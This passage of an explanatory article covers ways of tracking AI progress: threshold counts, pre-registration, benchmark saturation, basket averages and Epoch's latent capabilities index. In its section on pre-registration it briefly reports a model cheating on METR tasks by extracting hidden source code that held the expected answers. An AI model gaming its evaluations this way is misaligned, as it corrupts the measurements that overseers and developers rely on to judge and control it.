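# Counting pre-registered capability thresholds to track AI progress

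## What a threshold count is, and why progress is hard to track

A threshold count is a way of tracking progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Someone picks several tests, writes down in advance what result on each would count as an achievement, and later reports how many of those results AI systems have reached. Suppose a research group did this in December 2024 with the four made-up tests below, then looked up the best AI score on each test at two later dates.

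| Test | Unit | Result to reach | Best in June 2025 | Best in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam | per cent correct | 80% or more | 62% | 85% (met) |
| Office tasks | length of task, in hours of human work | 8 hours or more | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Video game | points | 10,000 or more | 11,200 (met) | 14,000 (met) |
| Speech transcription | per cent of words wrong | 3% or less | 6% | 2.8% (met) |

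The count was 1 of 4 in June 2025 and 3 of 4 in June 2026.

Each of these tests is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for testing AI systems. The second column gives each benchmark's native unit, which is the unit of its scores before any rescaling. A threshold is a stated value on one benchmark's native scale that a system either reaches or does not. For the transcription test, where lower is better, reaching the threshold means getting down to 3%. The threshold count is the number of thresholds on a fixed list that systems have reached by a given date.

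The count leaves out a lot of information. The office tasks went from 2 hours to 5, which looks like a big improvement, but the count did not move. In return, nobody in the group has to decide how many video game points are worth an hour of office work. Real results also come in different units that are hard to combine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives most scores in per cent correct. But it also lists 0.84 on a test of reading sheet music, 61.2 points on another firm's index, roughly 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, and several safety tests where a lower percentage is better.

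Pre-registration means publishing the thresholds, and the rules for judging them, before anyone knows the results. Without it, a researcher who sees a score of 85% can decide afterwards that 80% was the threshold that mattered. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025), a guide to designing tests of AI systems, similarly recommends that evaluators agree on thresholds while they design the test, rather than argue about them once they are running it.

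### Why one benchmark is not enough

Saturation is the main obstacle to the simpler method of plotting the best score on one good benchmark for ten years. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

A recent case is FrontierMath Tier 4, which the research group Epoch AI released in July 2025 as the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark. Mathematics professors and postdocs wrote most of its 50 problems, and each condensed weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), and Epoch had written on its site that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. (Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*,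 gives 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private.) By January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September 2026, fourteen months after launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

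The private set now has 41 problems, and a model that scores 97.6% has solved 40 of them. A better model can therefore gain only one more problem, whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

Even the scores from those fourteen months do not form one consistent series. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* logs changes to the original test. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text models could read and write per problem tenfold, because models kept hitting it. In January 2026 it adjusted several models' scores after finding faults in two problems. A full revision in June 2026 corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test. The corrections are too small to explain the rise. If the best model of July 2025 had solved all 12 of the problems that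 Epoch later fixed, it would have had at most 15 of 41, or 37%. But anyone who had pre-registered a threshold of "50% on Tier 4" at launch would have needed a rule about which version counts.

Changes in how AI is measured often make its progress hard to track. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but turned into an audit of the data, partly because new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and testers kept changing their procedures.

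When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually build a harder one, and scores start again near zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them, or 3%, and the other four models Epoch tested solved none. Astra's score on another mathematics test that same month was 97.6%.

Mathematics tests for AI have been replaced by harder ones several times. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a set of grade-school problems from about five years ago, on which an OpenAI model scored 55% and a group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. By 2023, OpenAI's best model could solve those problems easily, and it scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. High-school competition problems came next. When Epoch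 released the first FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the leading models scored below 2%. These scores can't be combined into a single trend line because the tests don't share a scale.

Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) already reported minimal progress on most of the benchmarks in Stanford's yearly AI report. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, the best system of 2021 got 91% right, and the best of 2022 improved on that by 0.1 percentage points. Benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

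*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure benchmark saturation. It takes the top five models on a benchmark and divides the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the differences between the five models are within the noise and close to 0 when the models are clearly spread out. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high. The share with a high index was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, though this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

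Tier 4 would not count as saturated on this index. OpenAI's announcement lists five models with scores between 73.2% and 97.6%, which the formula, with its default settings, converts to about 0.2. The top model has almost no room left to improve, but the scores of the models behind it are still spread out. Tier 4 is therefore still somewhat useful for comparing today's models, but almost useless for tracking how much the best system improves next year.

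Some groups have tried to build a longer series. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index to compare models too far apart for any single benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, from one-second jobs to full-day ones, to plot six years of models on one graph. At a 50% success rate, GPT-2 (2019) completed tasks that take people about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) completed tasks that take them about 50 minutes. But the tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and all are tidy, with clear criteria for success.

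### What kind of number a score is

Even if a benchmark lasts, its scores support fewer claims than people tend to make from them. Measurement theory sorts scales by the comparisons that make sense on them, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to AI.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. Exam marks are ordinal when used as a measure of ability. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be silly to say they are 50% better.

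An interval scale has steps of equal size. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to say that a room is heating up faster than before. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water.

A ratio scale also has a true zero. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds really does take twice as long as one who runs it in 10.

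An ordinal scale is enough to say that this year's best system is better than last year's, or that AI has passed a particular mark. To say that progress is speeding up, we need an interval scale, because we are comparing the sizes of steps. To say that one system is twice as capable as another, we need a ratio scale.

Benchmark scores are confusing because, as scores, they do belong to the third kind: 20% correct is exactly double 10% correct. But people usually care about the ability behind the score rather than the score itself, and the essay argues that a small step in score could be a large one in ability, or the reverse. Even the order of two models can depend on the test. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge (57.2% to 65.0%).

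Suppose the best AI system can handle tasks of 1 hour in the first year, 2 hours in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, with yearly gains of 1, 2 and 4, but steady if measured in doublings, with one each year. More data will not settle which description is right, because the disagreement is about the unit. The essay makes a similar point about two well-known graphs of AI progress, describing the nearly straight line from Epoch's capabilities index and the steep upward curve from METR's time horizons as essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

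Thresholds mostly avoid this. "Reached 4 hours" and "doubled twice from 1 hour" come true in the same year. If a rescaling f keeps scores in the same order, a score s is at or above a threshold t exactly when f(s) is at or above f(t). A threshold count therefore uses only the order of the scores on each benchmark, which is the most reliable information they give. But the steps in the count aren't equal either. Going from 1 of 4 thresholds to 3 of 4 does not mean that AI became three times as capable, since the third threshold may have been far harder to reach than the first.

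### Who keeps threshold lists

There are three main ways to summarise many benchmarks at once:

- A threshold count reports how many thresholds on a fixed list systems have met.
- A basket average rescales each benchmark's scores against reference points, such as random guessing and human performance, and takes a weighted mean.
- A latent index comes from a statistical model that uses many benchmark scores to estimate one capability number for each AI model.

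Basket averages and latent indices are both composite indices, which combine several benchmarks into a single number. Both rely on assumptions about step size that a threshold count doesn't need.

Lists of thresholds appear in public bets on whether AI will reach certain results by a certain date, in expert surveys, and in scorecards that grade old predictions. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* mentions 32 milestones from a 2016 expert survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks dated claims as open or pending where it is too early to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* sets a low-end and a high-end milestone for each topic and cites two AI models' verdicts on whether AI has met them. Many of these milestones are not strictly thresholds, because they name no benchmark and no score. For example, one high-end milestone is a text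 adventure game with ten hours of play that the essay's author considers as good as a particular classic.

Another source of thresholds is AI developers' safety frameworks, in which companies commit to stronger precautions as their models become more dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a need for better safeguards. Specifying the level in advance follows the idea of pre-registration, but the same review found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, on the speed of AI research, was quantified, and that Anthropic had not explained how it would measure that speed.

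No large evaluator seems to publish a threshold count as its headline figure. Epoch AI has its capabilities index, METR has the time horizon, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives each model one composite score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 57 for that model at its highest setting. Among official bodies, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, comes closest, but it uses an ordinal scale of described levels for different human abilities rather than a count. It has placed the most advanced language models at roughly level 3 for language.

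A small website called AGI.CLOCK (2026) shows a threshold count next to a composite index. It tracks six benchmarks, with expert human performance as the threshold on each, and in June 2026 its count was 6 out of 6. Like the score on a saturated benchmark, this count can't rise any further, however much AI improves, unless the site adds new thresholds.

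## How composite indices and basket averages turn scores into one number

A basket average takes four steps. Someone chooses the benchmarks, rescales every score to a common range, gives each benchmark a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. The rescaling needs two reference points per benchmark, a low one (often random guessing) that becomes 0 and a high one (often human performance) that becomes 1. A score rescaled in this way is a normalised score:

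normalised score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

Here is the calculation for the four made-up tests from the previous section, with made-up reference points.

| Test | Low and high reference | June 2025 | Normalised | June 2026 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam | 0% and 100% | 62% | 0.62 | 85% | 0.85 |
| Office tasks | 0 and 10 hours | 2 hours | 0.20 | 5 hours | 0.50 |
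| Video game | 0 and 20,000 points | 11,200 | 0.56 | 14,000 | 0.70 |
| Speech transcription | 10% and 0% of words wrong | 6% | 0.40 | 2.8% | 0.72 |

With equal weights, the average rises from 0.45 to 0.69. It reflects the improvement on the office tasks from 2 hours to 5, which did not change the threshold count because a count is the same sum with every score reduced to 0 or 1. But the average also depends on the choice of 10 hours as the top of the office scale. If the group had picked a 40-hour working week instead, the office scores would be 0.05 and 0.125, and the average would rise from 0.41 to 0.60. The year's progress would then look about a quarter smaller for the same AI performance.

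The stated weights can also mislead readers about how much each test affects the ranking. If every leading system scores between 0.80 and 0.82 on a test, that test hardly affects the ranking, even with a quarter of the weight. A test on which the same systems range from 0.2 to 0.7 will dominate the ranking with a much smaller weight.

### How the reference point can decide the winner

Suppose system A scores 20 on one test and 40 on another, while system B scores 10 and 80. Higher is better on both. An evaluator puts the scores on a common scale by dividing each one by a reference system's score on that test, then averages the two ratios.

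| System | Scores | Mean ratio if the reference system scored 5 and 40 | Mean ratio if the reference system scored 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 40 | (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 | (2 + 2) / 2 = 2.0 |
| B | 10 and 80 | (2 + 2) / 2 = 2.0 | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 |

A wins by 25% with the first reference system, and B wins by 25% with the second. A test on which the reference system scored low gets extra influence, because the low score inflates the ratios on that test.

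Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, discussed this problem for tests of computer speed and recommended the geometric mean. With two tests, that means multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root. With the first reference system, A gets √(4 × 1) = 2 and B gets √(2 × 2) = 2. With the second, A gets √(2 × 2) = 2 and B gets √(1 × 4) = 2, so they tie both times. Changing the reference system multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking.

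One drawback of the geometric mean is that it treats every doubling as equal, so going from 1% to 2% on one benchmark counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on another. Another is that a single zero makes the whole result zero, which is awkward for tracking AI because models often score zero on the hardest new benchmarks, such as Epoch's set of unsolved Erdős problems.

An ordinary average can hide a zero, which is the opposite weakness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides human-like cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-5 got a little under 60% overall but 0% for long-term memory storage, roughly the ability to keep learning from new experience. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities and 0% on memory storage would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% on all ten. The first would be much less useful for a job that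 takes months, but only the ten separate scores would show the difference.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a basket average for ranking language models. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index's fifth version in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category has 25% of the weight.

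| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | office projects with many source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | automating tasks in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | answering questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks in a computer terminal | 10% |
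| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | knowing facts (10%) and not making them up (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | expert questions from many fields | 10% |

The last step is to average the category scores. Raschka's online gallery of language models, which tracks the index, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

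AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, while the others produce percentages. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Here, each game is a comparison between two models' work. Elo ratings have no natural top or bottom, so converting them to a fixed scale requires choosing limits. Raschka subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. This gives a total very close to the official one for Mistral Large 4, so Artificial Analysis probably does something very similar. The best rating at launch, 1812 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, becomes 0.656 and contributes about 9.8 points to that model's total.

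The conversion determines how much an Elo gain counts relative to gains on other benchmarks. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, the same as a gain of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode or 7.5 on HLE-Diamond. Under the usual Elo formula, a model that gains 100 points would beat a formerly equal rival about 64% of the time. If the conversion had divided by 4,000 instead of 2,000, the same improvement in office work would count for half as much. Elo ratings also shift as new models join the comparisons, so Artificial Analysis freezes the ones it uses in the total, according to Raschka.

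At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Opus led on only three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models led on the rest. Someone who cared only about science would have ranked Astra first, since it beat Opus on both science tests (63% to 59% and 72% to 61%).

The new basket also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model, meaning a model whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it. The gap was 3 points in the previous version, v4.3, and 12 points in v5, where the best open-weights model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 46. Its developer had announced the weights but not yet released them. The best model with weights already released scored 32, which put it 26 points behind the leader.

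Much of the 12-point gap comes from two benchmarks that were new to the index. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond against 68% for Opus, which accounts for 3.1 points of the gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 34% against 59%, which accounts for another 3.75. Yet Kimi scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a basket with enough weight on that benchmark would have ranked it first. Artificial Analysis does not name the models behind the earlier 3-point gap, so new releases may explain part of the change.

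The results for different effort settings, which control how long a model works on a problem, provide cleaner evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scored 10 points higher than the same model at low effort in v4.3, and 20 points higher in v5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the difference grew from 20 points to 29. These comparisons keep the model fixed, so the change in basket must account for most of the increase.

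Something similar happened in September. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol as performing similarly on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, among other changes. After that, Astra led by 4 points. The new basket may well be better, partly because a benchmark with private questions is harder to game. But anyone who joined scores from before and after the change would see a jump that came from the new basket, not from any improvement in the models.

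Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside v5, and describes it as a consistent scale for comparing models released years apart. The charts in its *AI Trends* use the Progress Index to plot progress by date and by country, while the Intelligence Index still ranks the current leaders. The Progress Index is a latent index that uses the same family of statistical models as Epoch's.

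### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers in education developed item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. A student with 60% on a hard exam may be better than one with 80% on an easy exam, and the method estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the exam questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

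score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how fast scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

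Epoch uses two benchmarks, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks), that have the same difficulty (D) of 145.4 but different slopes (α), 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. For a model with an ECI (C) of 150, C − D is 4.6. This makes α(C − D) 0.97 on ARC-AGI, for an expected score of 72%, and 0.37 on WeirdML, for an expected score of 59%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

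Epoch works backwards from the scores. Suppose a new model gets 72% on ARC-AGI and 65% on WeirdML. The first score alone implies a capability of about 150, and the second about 153. The combined estimate will fall between the two, and closer to 150 if both benchmarks are equally noisy, because ARC-AGI's steeper curve gives a more precise estimate. Epoch does this for all models and benchmarks at once, estimating the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes along with the models' capabilities.

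The statistical model allows for real scores to scatter around the curve, with a different noise level for each benchmark. The scatter shrinks towards the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they scatter by 6 points around an expected 90% and by 2 around 99%. The fit gives a range of plausible values for each AI model's ECI, and Epoch reports the mean with a 90% interval.

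Epoch doesn't fill in missing scores, but fits the curves to whatever results exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a full table would hold. An old model and a new one that share no benchmarks can still be linked by models from the years between, as long as those share some benchmarks with each. Epoch leaves out models with too little data, currently those with fewer than four normalised scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

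The equation does not determine a unique scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero has no meaning on this scale, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The 2025 paper used a different convention, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65.

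These are some of the values that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 | 101.7 to 114.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
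| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Since then the record has risen to 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data.

Old scores can change too, because Epoch refits the whole model whenever new results come in. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 149.97 in the September table, just below GPT-5 Pro's 150.29. Epoch AI's more recent page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, lists them at 152 and 151, respectively. These shifts are well within the margin of error, but Claude Opus 4.5 would have gone from missing a threshold of "ECI 150 or more" to meeting it without any change to the model. This matters because some developers now use the index to trigger safety measures.

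### What a latent index does well

A latent index can cover a much longer period than any single benchmark. As Ho and colleagues point out, GPT-2 and the first GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. Strong recent models would all score near 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The index can place all of these models on one scale because other benchmarks separate them. A threshold list can also run for years, but only if it includes very hard thresholds from the start.

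The estimates also predict benchmark results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues also found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, against a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data to check. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

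The main advantage of an index over a count is that it can estimate the pace of progress. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Between then and the summer of 2026, the best ECI rose by 14 points a year, while the best ECI among non-reasoning models rose by 6. A count couldn't support this comparison because its steps are uneven.

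Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to the analysis as in the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

To test how far to trust such a finding, Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in data that had none. They recommend using it as an alarm that prompts further investigation. In the real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for a detection.

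### Where the steps on the scale come from

All of these claims about pace depend on a point representing the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. One objection is that the size of a point is determined by the curve assumed in building the index.

On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, going from 50% to 54% corresponds to about 0.8 ECI points, while going from 95% to 99% corresponds to about 7.9. Both gains are four percentage points, but the second counts for about ten times as much because of the logistic function. With another S-shaped curve that statisticians often use, based on the normal distribution, the factor would be about seven. Both curves put the models in the same order on this benchmark.

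With a lot of precise data, one of the curves might fit better. But that test assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark can have its own shape, stretching or squeezing any part of the capability scale and adjusting all the curves to match leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the scores can determine only the order of the models.

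This probably matters little for broad trends. The usual S-shaped curves are nearly identical in the middle of the range, and every model in the index must have several scores there. It matters more for a claim such as "this release was twice as big a step as the last one", especially at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues say they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

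A more serious worry is that benchmark makers tune their tests to current models. Artificial Analysis did this openly with the physics test in its basket, starting with 70 questions and dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. That is a sensible way to build a test that separates today's models, but an index that includes many such tests partly tracks what benchmark makers chose to measure. If they respond to reasoning models by releasing many new mathematics and coding tests, "general capability" will come closer to meaning what reasoning models are good at. Progress would then seem to speed up even if the models' other abilities kept improving at the old rate.

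Epoch and its co-authors accept much of this. Ho and colleagues write that their benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. They chose an S-shaped curve because benchmark scores tend to follow one over time and as developers use more computing power. Epoch also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, and its post about the paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calls the work "just an early attempt". Epoch's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to let people who disagree with the selection of benchmarks choose their own.

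Epoch's best defence of the acceleration claim is that *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four measures, including METR's time horizon, rather than the ECI alone. Agreement between them is evidence of a speed-up, because the time horizon has a natural unit that doesn't come from curve-fitting. But the evidence is weaker than if the four measures were independent. METR's tasks come mostly from software, and Epoch wants more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. If the speed-up happened mainly in those two fields, all four measures could show it.

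A large audit of AI research shows that findings can depend on the size of the steps. In *Frontier Lag*, a pre-registered study, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available AI. They searched a database for papers about language models and kept 18,574 that evaluated one. Among the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate a gap, the median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time of testing. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

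The claim that papers lag behind is about order, so it doesn't depend on the curve. The size of the lag is less certain, and not only because of the ECI. Most papers don't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and whose model has an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The claim that the gap is growing requires equal steps, meaning that a point represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. Even then, the gap can grow in points while staying the same in months. If researchers always test the best model from nine months earlier, their papers are 4.5 points behind when the frontier moves at 6 points a year and 10.5 points behind when it moves at 14. Gringras and Salahshoor check their results on two other scales, the Artificial Analysis index and the Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a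 site where users vote between two models' answers. Neither scale is guaranteed to have equal steps either.

### Whether one number is enough

A single number can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. When Ho and colleagues examined their equation's errors, they found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. For Google's Gemini models it was roughly the reverse. In an earlier analysis, researchers at Epoch had found a second dimension in the scores and named it "Claudiness", meaning good at code but poor at vision and mathematics.

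The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes the same questions count about twice as much, because the fit treats each half as separate evidence. So an index with ten coding tests and two vision tests favours models that are good at coding, although nobody at Epoch set a weight for coding. Highly specialised models can get a low ECI even if they excel in their own field. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity help with this.

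Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether one dimension is enough, using results from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations (each is one model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu asked whether they measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their numerical thresholds before the analysis.

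The first test used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu extracted three, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, well above the threshold of 50%. The standard rules for deciding how many factors to keep all indicated keeping only one. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

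In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. For the work-related benchmarks, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but probably real, since the 95% interval for the reduction in error excludes zero, and predictions for the other eight benchmarks also improved on average. The improvement appeared with linear models, which fitted the data best, but reversed with methods that use decision trees.

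One number therefore seems to capture most of the differences between these models while losing a little of the information in the individual scores. That loss is reasonable in a chart of the last five years, but less so when choosing between two models released in the same month. Zhu recommends publishing the individual scores next to the index.

The best models are usually the newest, so Zhu also tested how much of the first factor simply reflects release dates. The pre-registered threshold was a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the factor's share after adjusting for release date. The share fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per effort setting, the share fell 24.1 points, which would have easily met the threshold.

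## Choosing thresholds and fixing them in advance

In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated on some tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answers. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

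Suppose a researcher had been waiting for AI to reach a 24-hour time horizon but had not fixed a scoring rule. After seeing the results, they could have used the 71-hour estimate to say AI had reached it or the 11.3-hour estimate to say it had not, and given respectable reasons for whichever answer they wanted. If they had published the scoring rule in May, they would have had only one answer.

Analysts have the same freedom when they choose benchmarks and cut-offs. If 20 possible thresholds each have a 10% chance of being crossed by a certain date, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is crossed is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. An analyst who chooses a threshold after seeing the results will therefore usually have a surprising achievement to report. Scores on real benchmarks tend to move together, which lowers the figure, but the analyst still has many chances to find a surprising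 result.

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A drug trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and some will look good by luck. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before they enrol the first patient. Psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s, after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Brian Nosek and colleagues, in *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018), describe it as a way to separate predictions from "postdictions", which are explanations that researchers fit to data they have already seen. Postdictions can be useful, but researchers need different data to test them.

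This can happen without bad faith. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the problem the garden of forking paths. A researcher may run only one analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. On the made-up mathematics exam, an analyst who chooses a threshold of 80% after seeing the 2026 score might have chosen 60% a year earlier, when the score was 62%. The analyst might not notice that the threshold had moved.

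Sceptics can move thresholds too. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), on the blog Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman describes how someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and everyone then decides that the test never required intelligence. This happened with chess. Pre-registration leaves a record of what people thought beforehand, though it can't stop them from changing their minds.

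Naming a threshold early helps even if the record is informal. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that this proof meant more than earlier ones because people had spent three decades naming the problem as a warning sign. With earlier proofs, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But nobody had fixed how much of the work the AI had to do, and people soon disagreed about that.

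### What can justify a threshold

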